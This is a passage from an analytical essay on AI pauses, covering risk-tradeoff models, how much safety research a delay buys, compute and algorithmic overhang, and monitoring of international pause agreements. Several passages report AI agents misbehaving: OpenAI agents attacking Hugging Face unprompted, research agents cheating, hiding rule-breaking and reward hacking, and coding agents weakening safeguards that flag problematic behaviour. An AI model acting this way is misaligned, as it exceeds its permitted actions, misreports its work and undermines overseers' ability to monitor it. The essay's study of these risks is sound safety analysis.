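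With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, consumption has to grow 55-fold before v(c) reaches 10. That takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, so that doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, v(c) reaches 10 after only 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society shouldn't run the AI at all under either assumption about utility.

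Jones calls these risk levels completely made up, and the results depend heavily on them. The threshold for starting at all is a yearly risk of about 1.7% (10% divided by 6), and published estimates of AI risk are far too imprecise to distinguish 1% from 2%. The model also assumes no economic growth except from AI. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds growth from other sources, which weakens the case for accepting high risks because society gives up less by waiting.

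Longer lives can justify a much larger risk of extinction from AI than higher incomes can. If welfare has an upper limit, even infinite consumption can justify only a modest risk. But if AI also lowers ordinary mortality, it adds years of life, which are also what extinction would take away, and Jones finds that much larger risks can then be worth taking. Longer life also accounts for nearly all the benefit in Bostrom's basic model.

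Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what people should pay to make AI safer, assuming that someone will build it. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person. The United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

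The best level of spending also depends on how much risk money can remove. In the baseline case, AI carries a 1% extinction risk over ten years, and unlimited spending could eliminate half of it. Spending a year's output would remove half of that avoidable risk. Jones calculates that society should then spend 15.8% of its output every year for the decade, even if it gives no weight to future generations. In most of his scenarios, the best level is at least 1% of output a year. Spending nothing is best mainly when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

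We can also use Jones's $100,000 to convert the exchange rates between risk and delay into dollars. Someone who would accept a 0.1% extinction risk to avoid a year's delay is treating that year as worth at least $10,000 to each American alive today. The minimum is $1,000 for a 0.01% risk and $100,000 for a 1% risk. Economic growth alone would hardly justify the last figure, since even 10% growth adds only about $8,500 to annual output per person in the first year. The figure becomes more plausible if the extra growth lasts or if many people would die because of a year's delay.

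## Estimating how much safety extra time buys

Most of the results so far depend on safety productivity, which nobody has measured. Gan's figure of 8.3% a month is based on a judgement, and the yearly rates in Binder's and Bostrom's models are assumptions.

Researchers can't directly measure how much an extra month of research lowers the risk of catastrophe, because they would have to compare how often catastrophes happen with and without it, and this kind of catastrophe can happen only once. But they can measure some of the steps between their work and the risk, such as how much the methods they develop reduce models' misbehaviour on tests. That reduction lowers the risk only if it lasts in later, stronger models and the tests cover behaviour that could lead to a catastrophe.

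Suppose a month of research halves the failures on a set of tests, half of that improvement carries over to later models, and the tested behaviour accounts for a fifth of the hazard. The month then lowers later hazard by 5%. All three inputs are assumptions, and recent experiments provide a lot of evidence about the first, a little about the second and almost none about the third.

### An early estimate

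McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) was an early attempt at the whole calculation. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, though anything from 10% to 90% seemed possible. Alignment research would lower that risk over time. Diminishing returns would slow the decline, while more researchers would speed it up, as would more relevant research once it became clearer which techniques the first superintelligence would use. McAleese assumed these effects would roughly cancel out, so the risk would fall at a constant rate.

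One reader doubted that cutting the risk from 50% to 49% would take about as long as cutting it from 2% to 1%, unless the number of researchers grew exponentially. McAleese replied that the model might have underestimated diminishing returns.

How much safety extra time buys depends heavily on how the risk declines. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and the first year of research removes one percentage point. If every later year also removes one point, the risk is gone after 50 years. If each year instead removes 2% of the remaining risk, the risk is still 18% after 50 years, and going from 2% to 1% takes 34 years. Binder, Bostrom and Gan all use the proportional version, which builds in diminishing returns but still assumes researchers never run out of useful work.

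### Research that has to happen in order

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that alignment research consists largely of steps that must be done in order, extra years are worth more than extra staff. Suppose a solution takes ten steps of six months each, and dangerous systems will arrive in four years. Researchers will have finished eight steps by then. They would need a one-year delay to finish, since six months would leave them one step short.

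If only the finished solution lowers the hazard, the one-year delay provides all of the safety benefit and the six-month delay provides none. An average such as 8.3% a month would overstate the value of the six-month delay and greatly understate the value of the one-year delay.

A pause helps this kind of research as long as the researchers can keep working, and theoretical work may hardly need new models. But if a step consists mostly of coding and experiments, AI agents may be able to finish it in days, and the case for extra years then depends on the steps they can't shorten. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such steps exist but don't measure how many there are.

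### Research that more people or computing power can speed up

Where researchers can divide up safety work, money can replace some of the time. Developers could get the benefit of a year's delay by hiring more people and giving them more computing power instead. A pause still helps if it frees people and computing power and developers put them into safety work.

OpenAI, another leading AI developer, provides a small natural experiment. In July 2026, a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) shows that some reinforcement learning on its newest class of models, Astra, continued during this period. Most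 of the computing power for that training went to testing safety and security improvements.

In August, OpenAI put further security restrictions on Astra. The computing power allocated to it fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers shifted about 85% of that amount to other models. So restricting one model doesn't automatically move resources into safety, and a pause meant to do that would need a rule about where the resources go.

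EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the working weeks OpenAI classified as safety and alignment contributions also rose, by 77% between January and September. OpenAI put this down to new hires, staff changing teams and the aftermath of the July attack. The figure is an estimate of effort and doesn't measure how much safer the models became.

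### Studying stronger models

Some safety research has to wait for the right models to exist. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cheating. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

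If he is right, a year of delay was worth little in 2023 and is worth much more now. But the same argument could later be made about a delay today, because researchers in 2029 might look back on today's models as the bacteria.

A complete halt would help this research at first, since people could study today's models for longer before stronger ones arrived. Eventually it would hold the research back by leaving no new models to study. Nobody knows how long researchers could keep learning from the same models, and some failures may not appear in them at all. Amodei wants developers to keep training new models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, so researchers would still have new models to study.

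A single developer that drops out of the race has a similar problem. Carlsmith points out that it could put more of its resources into safety research and still share the results, but that it would fall behind the frontier. Its researchers would then work on weaker models than the ones that pose the danger, unless its competitors gave them access.

### AI systems that do alignment research

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an open problem in alignment: how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. Humans will face a similar problem when they supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The agents scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as one trained on correct answers.

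Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. But the agents worked 800 hours in total, more than twice the 336 hours that two people could work in a week without sleeping.

The agents' methods didn't always work elsewhere. The agents had found two of them using data on people's chat preferences. When Wen and colleagues tried these on mathematics and coding, one worked on both and the other only on mathematics. In Anthropic's production training system, one of the agents' best methods gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect this was because they didn't draw out the model's knowledge well enough, not because of the method itself.

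The experiment also shows a limit to adding more workers. When the agents chose their own directions, most soon settled on the same few approaches. Giving each agent a different starting direction led to faster progress and a higher final score.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could retrain a small model to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, giving in to users' false beliefs, and exploiting flaws in a goal. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for retraining methods. They found methods that reduced all ten. The improvements held up on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

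Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 noisy results, which biases it upwards. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, but they note that an agent costs about $4 an hour, while they paid the researchers $150.

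Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of their 1,601 runs in which they detected agents cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and some hid that they had broken a rule. In the earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, which let them score well without using the weak teacher.

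In both experiments, humans had already decided what the agents should improve and how to score it. Wen and colleagues expect designing those tests to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people direct agents in creating new tests for AI, and found that humans still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. It also found that current agents aren't good enough at locating reward hacks, cases where a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. So agents can already do a lot of alignment research cheaply, but they are weakest at making sure that the score measures what it is supposed to.

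### How unevenly automation speeds up research

OpenAI's figures for its own research are similarly uneven, EconoTimes reports. In October 2026, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The type of task mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise may not be due only to better agents.

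High success rates on some tasks don't speed up a whole project by the same amount. If agents did 80% of a project's work instantly and didn't help with the other 20%, the project would go five times as fast, and making the agents even better at the 80% wouldn't speed it up further. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks. These figures will also date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

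Carlsmith argues that the time available for alignment research still matters even if AI systems do all of it. Suppose AI agents make both safety research and capability research ten times as fast. Dangerous systems then arrive in a tenth of the time, so the same amount of safety work gets done before they arrive as would have been done without the agents. But if a pause stops only capability research, each month of it allows as much safety work as ten months would have without the agents.

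A pause can also hold back automated safety research, because the agents stop improving while it lasts. A stricter pause that took the best existing models out of use would hold it back much more. In a hypothetical survey by OpenAI, the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep their coding agents. If safety researchers feel the same way, losing their agents to such a pause would be about as bad for their work as losing 40% of their team.

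### What a year or two could buy

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if developers use the time for alignment. He knows the technology well and runs a company that wants to keep building it. He doesn't estimate how large the reduction would be.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years. He doesn't believe that humanity is only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI systems speeding up the research.

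The two may disagree less about safety productivity than about how much risk is acceptable. At Gan's fitted rate, a one-year pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and a two-year pause cuts it to 18%, which is a large reduction by most standards. Getting it down to 5% would take about four years, and only if research kept up its pace throughout. Because the rate is illustrative, these figures can't establish who is right, but they do show that both positions could be correct.

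*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk from building AI depends on people's choices, and rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. How much safety a year of extra time buys also depends on how developers use it. A year spent on the hardest alignment problems may be worth many times more than a year of routine testing, so no single rate can apply to every pause.

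A measure may also gain much less time than its length suggests. Amodei supports a waiting period of 60 to 90 days in which developers couldn't use a significantly stronger new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. As worded, the proposal would still let them use the new model for alignment research. Lifland estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

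In Lifland's model, postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true delay would be slightly longer. At Gan's illustrative rate, two and a half extra days of safety research would lower later hazard by about 0.7%, while two extra months would lower it by 16%.

### Whether today's methods will work on stronger systems

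All these calculations assume that research on today's models makes later ones safer, the assumption pessimists doubt most. If Yudkowsky is right that some failures will appear only near or beyond the point where a system could kill everyone, researchers could make steady progress on every failure they can see and still hardly lower the later hazard. The experiments don't refute this, because a model 4.7 times larger than a very small one is still far from superintelligent, and one of the agents' best methods showed no clear benefit in a real production system.

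Automated research could even do harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that it could convince developers that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if none of the AI agents doing the research is trying to sabotage it. Many alignment problems have no reliable test, so researchers work on substitute goals and use their judgment to evaluate the results. Human researchers make errors too, but the paper argues that agents' errors would probably be harder to spot, because they may not look like human errors and because agents that share training data and internal values are likely to get the same things wrong.

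Suppose ten reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If they all have the same blind spot, the chance is 20%, and hiring more reviewers with that blind spot wouldn't reduce it. A developer who released a dangerous system because it passed such a review would have been better off with no review. Safety productivity can therefore be negative, a possibility that Gan's model leaves out.

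Developers share some of these worries. OpenAI hopes automated researchers will help solve alignment, but it says more capable systems can become harder to monitor and it can't assume that safety will keep up. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

One answer is to use agents only where a test can settle whether a method works. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly for this reason. This restriction makes hidden errors less likely, but it leaves out problems that may matter most, such as how to supervise systems smarter than ourselves. Wen and colleagues argue that a general way to train strong models with weak supervision would let people extend automated research to problems without a clear score, but their own results are still far from providing one.

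Carlsmith thinks trying to make automated alignment researchers safe is worth serious effort, even for people who expect alignment to be difficult. Gan's break-even point of about 0.17% a month gives some support to the view that modest progress is enough. An early pause would still break even if the 5% in the example at the start of this section were nearly thirty times too high. This answers the worry that little of today's research will carry over, at least on Gan's assumptions, but not the worry that the research will mislead people.

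### What would raise or lower the estimate

The most useful new evidence would be about how well safety methods carry over to newer models. A developer could take a method that works on one generation of models, apply it unchanged to the next two, and publish how much of the improvement remained. If most of it remained, estimates of safety productivity should rise, particularly if the newer models were much more capable and not just larger. If researchers had to start again with every generation, the estimates should fall substantially.

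Developers could also test how well reviewers catch misleading results, by planting flaws in some safety studies and counting how many the reviewers find. Comparing human reviewers, AI reviewers and mixed teams would show whether they miss the same flaws. A high detection rate would make negative productivity less likely, although real flaws may be subtler than planted ones.

Evidence about the value of time itself is harder to get. Researchers could give similar teams the same alignment problem with different deadlines and amounts of computing power. If a team with twice the computing power finished in half the time, spending more on computing power could replace much of a delay. If it took almost as long as teams with less, Yudkowsky and Soares's case for extra years would be stronger.

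Outside the laboratory, the rate of serious incidents per hour of agent work would be useful evidence, provided monitoring stayed equally good. A falling rate while agents became more capable would suggest that safety research is keeping up. The estimate of how much safety extra time buys should fall if agents kept causing serious incidents of kinds nobody had thought to test for, even if they did well on existing tests.

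## Checking whether a pause stores up faster progress

Gan's value for a month's pause assumes that AI development resumes at its old pace afterwards, which may well be wrong. Companies would probably keep buying chips during a pause, and researchers would keep finding better methods. Developers could use these chips and methods when the pause ended, and progress might be much faster than before.

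People call this unused potential an overhang. A compute overhang consists of chips and data centres that developers could use to train stronger systems if the pause allowed it. An algorithmic overhang consists of better methods that nobody has yet applied to the largest systems.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term in an older sense, for a world that already has plenty of computing hardware when somebody first writes the software for powerful AI. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* points out that many more powerful AIs would then probably follow the first almost at once. This can happen without a pause, but a pause could make it worse, because the chips that pile up could train a stronger system and then run many copies of it.

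Some people think overhang makes a pause harmful. Others think it makes a pause less useful than its length suggests, and still others think the rules of a pause should limit how much overhang builds up. People often conflate these claims, but a pause that loses half its benefit to a rebound is still worth something.

### How much of the delay survives

If computing power doubles every six months, developers end a two-year pause with 2⁴ = 16 times as much of it as they had at the start. They would have had the same chips by then without a pause, but the pause leaves their best models two years behind, so they can make the next stretch of progress faster than they otherwise would have.

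How much delay is left depends on how fast they catch up. The table assumes a two-year pause starting now and shows how much later three levels of capability would arrive than without the pause.

| Progress after the pause | Level due in year 1 | Level due in year 3 | Level due in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace, no catch-up | 2 years late | 2 years late | 2 years late |
| Half the lost ground regained at once | 1 year late | 1 year late | 1 year late |
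| Double speed until back on trend | 1.5 years late | 6 months late | On time |
| All the lost ground regained at once | 1 year late | On time | On time |

Even if developers catch up completely as soon as a pause ends, anything that would have arrived during the pause is still delayed. Overhang therefore undermines a pause least when dangerous AI is close. If dangerous AI is five years away and developers have caught up completely by then, the pause doesn't postpone it at all. Researchers still have five years, but they spend more of that time with weak models and less with strong ones.

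### The case that a pause does net harm

Belrose (2023) argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that this exchange could make a pause worse than no pause. Most proposals at the time would have restricted AI training but not hardware research. The computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, capabilities would jump.

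Belrose thinks almost all the risk of a misalignment catastrophe comes from jumps like that. When each system is only modestly stronger than the last, researchers can find and correct its faults, and use well-tested older systems to help align the new one. After a jump, they would have much less time, and their trusted systems would be far weaker than the one they needed to check. Belrose also thinks alignment research stagnated before 2020, when the field had no general-purpose models to experiment on, and expects it to stagnate again during a pause.

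The hardware figures probably understate the build-up, because they cover only the falling price of computing power, and companies buy more chips every year. But Belrose also argues that progress is gradual by default because each increase in computing power brings a smaller gain in capability than the last. If so, diminishing returns would also make the jump after a pause smaller.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used a related argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly. He argued that if the smartest AI systems always need most of the world's computing power, no single breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of them, so society has time to adapt. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system of that size might soon design algorithms and chips that let thousands of faster ones run. A modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small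 city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb, so there is a lot of room to improve efficiency. And if training takes up most of the hardware, that hardware can run copies as soon as training ends.

They add that Altman went on to build far more computing hardware, which they think exposed the argument as an excuse. That may be evidence about his motives, but it doesn't show that the argument was wrong. The point about hardware becoming available after training is a better reply, because it means racing ahead can create an overhang of the older kind.

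Belrose's argument also depends on the catch-up being very fast. Developers would have to install the hardware, complete long training runs and learn from the results, and some of those steps must happen in sequence. A pause reduces researchers' time with strong models only if developers get through the overhang faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause. If going from today's models to dangerous ones would normally take only a year or two, a pause can't reduce that time by much.

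### A pause that teaches nothing

Gan's model shows how large this effect could be in one scenario. Computing power doubles every six months, and research speed rises with its square root, so at any given level of capability, research speed doubles every year. Suppose a developer pauses for n months, starting in month z, and then returns to its usual division of computing power. A level that would have arrived in month t₀ now arrives in month t, where:

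2^(t/12) = 2^(t₀/12) + C

C = 2^((z + n)/12) − 2^(z/12)

C is the research that the pause displaced, which the developer has to make up before reaching any later level. For a 12-month pause at the start, C is 1, and the takeoff period ends in month 23.2 instead of month 18. The next level after the pause arrives a full year late, but the delay shrinks to 5.2 months by the end. A 24-month pause moves the end to month 30.5, a delay of 12.5 months.

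Now suppose safety research achieves nothing at all. The step hazard is the same with or without the pause. Waiting for 12 months adds 0.028 of state hazard from the first model. Afterwards the developer spends half as long as it would have at the first levels and about three quarters as long at the last, which avoids 0.201 of state hazard. The change in cumulative hazard is:

ΔH = 0.028 − 0.201 = −0.173

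That lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75% to about 70%. This pause helps only because of the overhang, which lets the developer wait with a fairly safe model and then move quickly past the dangerous ones.

A later pause holds progress at a more dangerous model, so the hazard during the pause rises with its starting date. The hazard avoided afterwards hardly changes with the starting date, and the two hazards are equal for a pause that starts in month 12.8. A pause that starts after that raises the risk if no one learns anything from it. Even an early pause would raise the risk if every model had the same state hazard, because the takeoff period would still end later than it would without a pause.

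The 4.7 points also depend on Gan's even split between state and step hazard. The same pause would lower the risk by about 10 points if all the hazard were state hazard, but would not change the risk if it were all step hazard.

### When faster progress is more dangerous

Belrose objects that hurrying is itself dangerous. Gan's result doesn't account for this because it corresponds to ζ = 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, where hazard is proportional to speed. If ζ is above 1, hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, so catching up after a pause makes every later step riskier.

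Take ζ = 2, where doubling the speed doubles the risk of each step. After the 12-month pause, the developer takes the first steps at twice the full-speed pace and the last ones about 35% faster. On Gan's other assumptions, that adds 0.287 of step hazard:

ΔH = 0.028 − 0.201 + 0.287 = +0.114

The chance of catastrophe rises from 75% to 78%, so the pause does harm in this case. It breaks even when ζ is about 1.6. Nobody has measured ζ for AI, so we don't know whether it is above or below that value.

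This harm appears when safety research achieves nothing. The next table adds Gan's fitted safety productivity, with safety research getting its usual share of computing power during the pause. All figures are illustrative, and those for ζ = 2 come from extending Gan's equations.

| 12-month pause at the start | Safety research achieves nothing | Fitted safety productivity |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 75% | 75% |
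| Pause, then the old pace | 76% | 40% |
| Pause, then catch-up, ζ = 1 | 70% | 52% |
| Pause, then catch-up, ζ = 2 | 78% | 59% |

When safety research is productive, the catch-up reduces the pause's benefit even at ζ = 1, because it removes some of the research time the pause provided. By the end of the takeoff period, the pause has added 5.2 months of safety research instead of 12. The risk falls by 23 points, compared with 35 if progress had resumed at the old pace. This supports the claim that pauses help less than they seem to, but not that they do net harm, since the pause lowers the risk by 16 points even at ζ = 2.

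Belrose's point about weak models could change that. In this scenario, the developer gains 12 months with the first model and loses 6.8 months with later ones. If a month of safety research on later models is worth more than about 1.8 months on the first, researchers end the takeoff period knowing less than they would have without the pause. But nearly all the lost time comes from the lower half of the capability range. The upper half, where Gan puts three quarters of the danger, takes 2.1 months instead of 2.9. So the objection is strongest if researchers learn much more in the final few weeks than at any earlier point.

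### Build-up during an international pause

Growing computing power can also cause problems before a pause ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two rival countries that agree to stop capability research when one is six months ahead. The follower could secretly resume research and overtake the leader before anyone notices.

A secret programme that starts when the pause begins would need 12 months to catch up. That is twice the six-month lead because the follower gets most of its progress by copying the leader, and copying slows down as the gap closes. But the follower's computing power keeps growing during the pause even if it obeys the agreement, so a programme that starts after 12 months needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after 24 months needs 5.7. The time available to respond therefore falls by about half over those two years, even though the gap in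 capability looks the same throughout.

The less time the countries have to respond, the better their monitoring must be. Let m be the rate at which monitoring detects a secret programme, and w the number of months within which they must detect it to respond in time. The chance of doing so is 1 − e^(−mw). In Gan's example, this deters cheating if m is at least 0.383/w. Monitoring costs money, and neither country will pay more than it gains from the agreement, so m can be at most 0.056 a month.

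The agreement therefore fails once w falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. The agreement would last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would never sign it if monitoring cost twice as much. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only 10.9 months. If computing power stopped growing, the agreement would not fail for this reason.

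These dates come from values that Gan chose for illustration. The result also assumes that even a temporary lead is decisive. In the same scenario, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the end of the takeoff period first. A country that cared only about who reaches that point first would have less to fear from a secret programme.

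Still, stored-up progress is a serious problem for long pauses. Gan describes a plan from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. If computing power doubled every six months, it would grow 1,024-fold over those five years.

### Would companies keep buying chips?

A doubling time of six months is towards the fast end of recent measurements. The research group Epoch AI tracks the supply of AI chips, and a November 2026 entry in its *Our latest work* puts the growth of computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, or a doubling about every nine months. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists another Epoch figure, with global AI computing capacity doubling every seven months. At those rates, a two-year pause would end with about 7 to 11 times as much computing power as it began with, compared with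 16 times in the example. Individual developers may grow faster than the industry. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing power is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

A pause might also slow this growth. AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for some specialised ones, so if developers couldn't train stronger models, chipmakers would have less reason to expand. Investors might put their money elsewhere, and fewer people would enter the field.

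But developers also need chips to serve customers, which they would keep doing during a pause on stronger models. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than computing capacity. Factories already under construction would probably open anyway. A short pause may therefore hardly reduce the build-up, while one that investors expected to last many years could reduce it a lot.

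The difference matters a good deal. The table applies Gan's research equations to a 24-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, with different amounts of growth in computing power during the pause. After the pause, computing power again doubles every six months.

| Growth in computing power during the pause | Length of takeoff period after the pause | Delay left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 24 months |
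| 4-fold | 11.2 months | 17.2 months |
| 16-fold | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |

If the pause halved the growth rate of computing power to one doubling a year, about five more months of delay would remain. Even with 16-fold growth, half the delay remains in this model, because 16 times the computing power makes research only four times as fast.

### Do better methods pile up too?

Algorithmic overhang is harder to estimate. Suppose training methods also became 16 times as efficient during a two-year pause. With 16 times the hardware as well, developers would have the equivalent of 256 times as much computing power. This figure assumes that researchers can keep finding better methods at the usual rate without large training runs.

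Recent research gives reason to doubt that. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made the initial training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, and they estimate that everything else added less than another tenfold.

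Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in larger training runs. The biggest innovation was the switch from LSTMs, an older design for processing text, to transformers, the design behind current language models. Transformers were about 8 times as efficient at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one. The other large gain came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. These two changes make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

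If only the remaining 12% could build up while a pause held back large training runs, methods would become about 1.4 times as efficient instead of 16 times, and the combined overhang would be 22-fold instead of 256-fold. This is a rough illustration, since future innovations may not follow the same split.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also concludes that the most important advances tend to depend on computing power. In its tests on a small model, those advances made no difference or slightly hurt performance, while the others helped at every size. Researchers restricted to small experiments might therefore overlook the methods that matter most. They might also invent such a method but discover its full effect only after the pause, in which case the restriction would delay the gain without preventing it.

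How much this limits the overhang depends on what the pause forbids. A ban on only the very largest training runs would still allow fairly large experiments, so better methods could keep building up. The evidence also has gaps, because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from models they trained with at most 29 million adjustable values, which is tiny by current standards. They studied initial training up to 2023, so their results don't cover later gains from reinforcement learning or letting models reason for longer.

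### What falling costs add

The cost of using AI has been falling much faster than the cost of computing power. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measures the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 13-fold a year, about six times as fast as the cost of computing power. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The longer report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), gives the average fall as 47% a quarter.

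If that rate continued through a two-year pause, the same budget would buy 169 times as much AI work at a fixed level of performance. This is close to the older sense of overhang, because developers could run far more copies of the models they already had. Belrose similarly argues that existing models do better when developers can pay for them to try many ideas and check their own work. So a pause in training wouldn't completely stop capabilities from improving.

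The 169-fold fall in cost, though, doesn't imply an equally large overhang for building stronger systems. *GATE* (2025), which models the economic effects of AI automation, warns that algorithmic progress may be faster at making existing capabilities cheaper than at producing new ones. The fall may also depend partly on stronger models. If developers make cheap models by teaching them to imitate expensive ones, a pause would slow the fall as well.

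### Overhang in other technologies

If pauses usually stored up faster progress, we might expect to find examples in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event interrupted a steady trend and rapid growth back towards the trend followed. The search found no good example.

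The closest example of a pause storing up faster progress was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when war diverted industry to other work, and didn't properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once someone put one in a car, the record rose extremely quickly for two years. It never quite returned to the old trend, and then it stalled again. Optical cables showed a clearer pause and catch-up, but for a technical reason, since the next generation needed three improvements at once. Another possible case, from the discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, was the US navy between the world wars, but the navies of the other great powers showed no such pattern.

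AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift restrictions completely. For example, after scientists paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, strict guidelines replaced the pause, and the rules are still tighter than before 1974. Bans also drive away investors and skilled people, who may not come back quickly. Advocates of nuclear power hope that lighter regulation would return construction costs to their 1960s level, but they don't expect costs to fall to where the old trend would have taken them by now.

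This is decent evidence that catch-up growth isn't the normal result of a pause, but it's weaker evidence about AI, because the search found few technologies that an outside event had stopped and then released. One reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, whereas the bottleneck for AI may be computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not AI developers are allowed to use it. Jet engines also fit that description, since they improved because they were needed for aircraft, and they produced the one clear rebound in the search. AI chips would likewise keep improving if enough customers wanted them for running existing models.

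### Restarting without a jump

The rules for ending a pause can limit the rebound. In Gan's model, a developer that has waited a year has four times as much computing power, so it can follow the original full-speed path using an eighth of it for capability research instead of half. After two years, it needs only a thirty-second. A rule that capped capability research at that share would keep the whole delay, and the developer could use the rest of its chips for customers or safety research.

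The benefit is noticeable even when the pause is very productive. Gan considers a 12-month pause in which the developer moves its computing power from capability research to safety research. If the developer then follows its original path a year late, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If it returns to using half its computing power for capability research, the chance is 20%, although part of that difference comes from starting the second pause six weeks later.

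Belrose doubts that a gradual restart would solve the problem, because the hardware that developers could legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause, and governments would probably end the pause hastily or through a messy compromise. In Gan's model, a strict enough limit does prevent the faster growth, so enforcement is the more serious worry. After two years, developers would have to keep nearly all their chips out of capability research while competitors were tempted to use theirs for it. The limit would also have to tighten as methods improved, because better algorithms allow faster progress with the same share of chips.

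Governments could instead limit the number of new chips. That would reduce the overhang and give countries more time to respond to a secret programme, but it would leave less computing power for customers and safety research. The limit would have to start early because it wouldn't affect chips that companies have already installed.

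## Choosing when to use a limited delay

A country can hold back its own AI developers only for as long as it stays ahead of its rivals. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. So suppose that developers can delay for at most 12 months in total.

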